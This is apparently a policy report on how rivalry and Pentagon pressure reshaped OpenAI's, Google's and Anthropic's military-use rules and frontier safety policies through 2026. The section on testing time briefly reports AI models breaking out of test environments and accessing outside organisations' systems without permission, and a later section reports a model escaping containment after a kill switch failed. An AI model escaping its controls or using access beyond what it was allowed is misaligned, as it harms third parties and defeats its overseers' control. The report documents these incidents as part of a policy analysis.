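Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January, OpenAI replaced it with a shorter policy that told users not to harm themselves or others. The new policy's examples still included developing or using weapons but not "military and warfare", so an army could now use the company's models for translation, logistics or cyber defence. After The Intercept noticed the change, an OpenAI spokesperson explained it without mentioning rivals, saying that some national security work fitted the company's mission, such as a project on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

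The remaining ban on weapons was open to interpretation. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, to improve systems that detect and bring down hostile drones. Many people would call such a system a weapon, even though it destroys machines to protect soldiers.

Google's rules were stricter and its change was larger. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the programme that became the Maven Smart System. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed the whole list. The new principles promise human oversight and due diligence, in line with international law and human rights. These promises are much harder for outsiders to check than a ban.

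Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead. This is direct evidence that Google used rivalry to justify dropping an ethical limit. It is weaker evidence that rivalry was the real cause, because a company that wants defence contracts would prefer to give democracy, not revenue, as its reason.

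### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic also relaxed its terms for national security customers. But its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Its model Claude was the first leading model to run on the military's classified networks.

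In a public statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the limit on weapons by saying that today's models were not reliable enough to control them without human oversight. He justified the limit on surveillance by saying that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. In this report's terms, the first limit was partly a safety investment and the second was an ethics investment. Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might one day be critical to national defence.

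Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for contracts that permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used against foreign technology firms. He also barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). He wrote that soldiers would not be hostage to the "ideological whims of Big Tech", in a post quoted by Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

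Taken literally, the order to contractors put much more than $200 million at risk. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and also work for the armed forces, so they might have had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Hendrix's timeline of the dispute cites a Washington Post report of 4 March that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran. This continued use made the danger look less urgent than the government claimed, although a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

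### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March. On 27 August she ruled that it was "illegal and baseless", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. Her final order also reversed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and pick another supplier. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, considers this distinction the centre of the case.

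The other designation rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that Claude posed the kind of risk the law covers. The government had argued that Anthropic could sabotage military systems. An Anthropic executive testified that Claude ran on an isolated network and that the company could neither access it remotely nor switch it off.

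On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

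As of December 2026, the surviving designation bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they may do other business with Anthropic. The military has also removed Claude from its own systems. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was part of so many systems that the work took until about October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of BBC reporting. Even if Anthropic wins its case, a court is unlikely to make the Pentagon buy from it again.

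### What rivals signed

Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before the deadline. KEYT reported that OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's order, in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's concerns. Altman later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

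OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes, but it bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, does not always require such control, so the contract could allow a use that Anthropic would have refused. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon's planned rewrite of the directive should not loosen the contract's limits. The company also kept its own safety filters and provides the models only through the cloud, which makes it hard to run one on board a drone.

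Google followed in April, according to The Information. Its agreement reportedly says that the models should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over the government's lawful decisions. On 1 May the Pentagon signed classified contracts with seven companies, as the blog article *Anthropic vs. Pentagon 2026* (2026) reports.

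Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the armed forces of AI for long, so its direct effect on how they fight was probably small. This is the usual argument against restraint by one company. But the refusal had some influence on OpenAI, which had to explain in public how its limits compared with Anthropic's and strengthened them within days. Replacing Claude also took about seven months, which suggests that a supplier whose product is already in use has more bargaining power than one still competing for the work.

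### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Frontier safety policies describe dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and the safeguards a company must have before it continues developing or deploying a model. They don't usually mention the military. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published and revised such policies.

| Date | Company | What the policy said |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind, except perhaps in an extreme emergency |
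| December 2023 | OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower safeguards if a rival reaches a dangerous level without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
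| February 2026 | Anthropic | No general promise to pause alone |

By April 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to weaken their safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones, but under different conditions. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's 2024 clause, in a footnote, required the company to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest because it does not say how many companies must adopt similar safeguards.

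As in Tan's model, one company's restraint prevents little harm if a rival has already released an equally dangerous system. But several companies can reason this way in turn. If company A drops a safeguard and B lowers its own to just above A's level, C can cite both to justify lowering its safeguards. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above its rival's would limit each reduction, but it would not stop companies from making further ones.

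These clauses also contradict, at least in spirit, an earlier joint promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including these three, agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The promise made no exception for cases where a rival was careless, but each company set its own thresholds and could revise them later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

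Anthropic's first safety policy, of September 2023, committed it to pause training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third major version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped this as a general commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

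Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it did not make sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the most explicit statement by any of the three companies that competition led it to give up a safety commitment. Anthropic's decision also fits the definition of a race to the bottom better than the earlier clauses do, because the company did not wait for a particular rival to release a dangerous system.

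The company also said that tests had proved poor at showing whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it was often unclear when a pause should begin. It thought a single company could not meet the strictest security levels, and it had hoped governments would make similar rules compulsory, but they had not. In exchange, the new policy requires regular public reports on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases. These reports help outsiders judge what Anthropic is doing, but publishing them does not stop a training run.

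The new policy came out on the day that Amodei met Hegseth. Anthropic gave up one limit because rivals would not match it, and two days later refused to give up two others, although rivals were ready to. The difference probably lies in what the company stood to lose. Refusing the Pentagon endangered a contract and some business relationships, but Anthropic could keep improving its models as fast as before. Pausing development would have meant losing its place at the frontier, which it regards as the source of its influence over safety. Competition seems to put the most pressure on rules that slow development.

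### Testing time, spending and ratings

There is less evidence about what companies did than about what their policies promised. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models. Two years earlier, testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Both can be true, because a program can run thousands of known tests overnight but may not devise new ones.

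In July 2023 OpenAI also promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. Fortune, citing people familiar with the work, reported that the team never received the promised share. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". His account is consistent with competition between companies, though a growing business with no close rival might also have favoured its products.

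In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Safeguards failed at both companies, which have quite different reputations, but these incidents do not show how much more testing would have prevented them.

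Some companies' independent safety ratings improved even as competition became more intense. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade the leading AI companies on safety. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it has no obvious motive to be generous. However, the method changed between editions, and the grades partly reward companies for publishing documents. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of superintelligence.

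### Competition, government, money and changed beliefs

Competition explains the changes to safety policies better than the changes to military rules, because the companies cited it in writing as a reason for the former. The pressure on Anthropic to choose between its limits and its contract came from the Pentagon, a customer with the power to punish it, rather than from a rival. But competition made the Pentagon's threat credible, because Hegseth could remove Claude knowing there were possible substitutes. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements by June. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the government would have had to negotiate with it or compel it.

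Domestic politics mattered too. McCarter & English's *Don’t Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* says Pentagon officials themselves reportedly called the designation "ideologically driven". The administration was not united either. Curi's (2026) *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* describes how the Pentagon had to restate its position in September after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The race with China alone would have given the government a good reason to keep using one of the best American models.

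Revenue from the Pentagon was too small to have much influence on Anthropic's decisions. The company said in February 2026 that its annual revenue was running at $14 billion. Even if the Pentagon had paid the whole $200 million within one year, that would have been about 1.4 per cent of the total. Commercial revenue is a stronger motive and hard to separate from competition, because a company that releases its model late loses customers to whoever released first.

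Some people at these companies also sincerely changed their minds. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made defence work more respectable among American engineers, and Anthropic learned from experience with real models that its early thresholds were vague. Competition could still have influenced these changes of mind, because a company under pressure to move faster will find it easier to accept evidence that an old rule was unnecessary.

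### Limits that companies kept at a cost

Several companies have kept expensive limits for a time despite competition. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new AI principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may not have won the contract even without the principles.

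In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic let a selected group of companies use it first to repair their systems. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) mentions among its related stories that OpenAI paused training its most powerful models in September after one escaped containment and a kill switch failed. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

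Companies set most of these limits in response to a specific, visible danger. An escaped model or a tool for hackers can embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits within weeks, so caution is also in its own interest. Google had no such incentive to keep its 2018 principles, and it abandoned them less than seven years later. Anthropic's refusal in February is the hardest to explain by self-interest, though the company may have gained goodwill among employees and customers who dislike military AI.

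### From voluntary reviews to the White House accord

A rule that applied to every company would remove the excuse that rivals might not follow. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Trump administration, which had begun by removing AI regulations, became more cautious in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release. An earlier draft had proposed a window of 90 days, but PPC Land (2026) reports that the final order cut it to 30 after industry objected. Since a joint delay would affect every participant, the objections cast doubt on the view that companies would willingly slow down if their rivals did too. The framework is confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asked Trump to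 publish it.

On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
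- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers resemble the way banks manage financial risk, and they could catch a manager who ignores a warning. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and it creates no new regulatory requirements. TechSpot notes that it mentions no penalties and that companies seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. An auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The accord does not mention the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards, and it sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that such audits would reduce the danger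 much less than a common rule would.

The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were already taking responsibility. The text allows both readings because it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and these meetings could matter more than the four layers if the companies use them to agree on limits.

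### The proposal by Altman and Brockman

Two months later, on 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such limits. AI developers would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Unlike the accord, the limits would restrict capability directly, so if everyone obeyed them, no company could gain an advantage by rushing past one.

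Developers would need a shared measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that actually comes next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word *i*. If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, and for years models have become more capable as their perplexity has fallen.

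Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he doubted that perplexity was a good measure. It misses much of what makes a model capable, and companies could easily manipulate it. A limit on perplexity would also give them a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or planning an operation without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so the model could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

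He objects to the measure, not to the idea of a limit, and a combination of tests might be harder to manipulate. Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in the choice, because each would prefer a measure on which its own models have room to grow. The proposal has bigger problems than the choice of measure. Competition law may restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and Chinese companies would have to take part or stay far enough behind. Still, publishing comparable figures is more than the two companies had done before, and it would be the first step towards checking any limit they agreed on.
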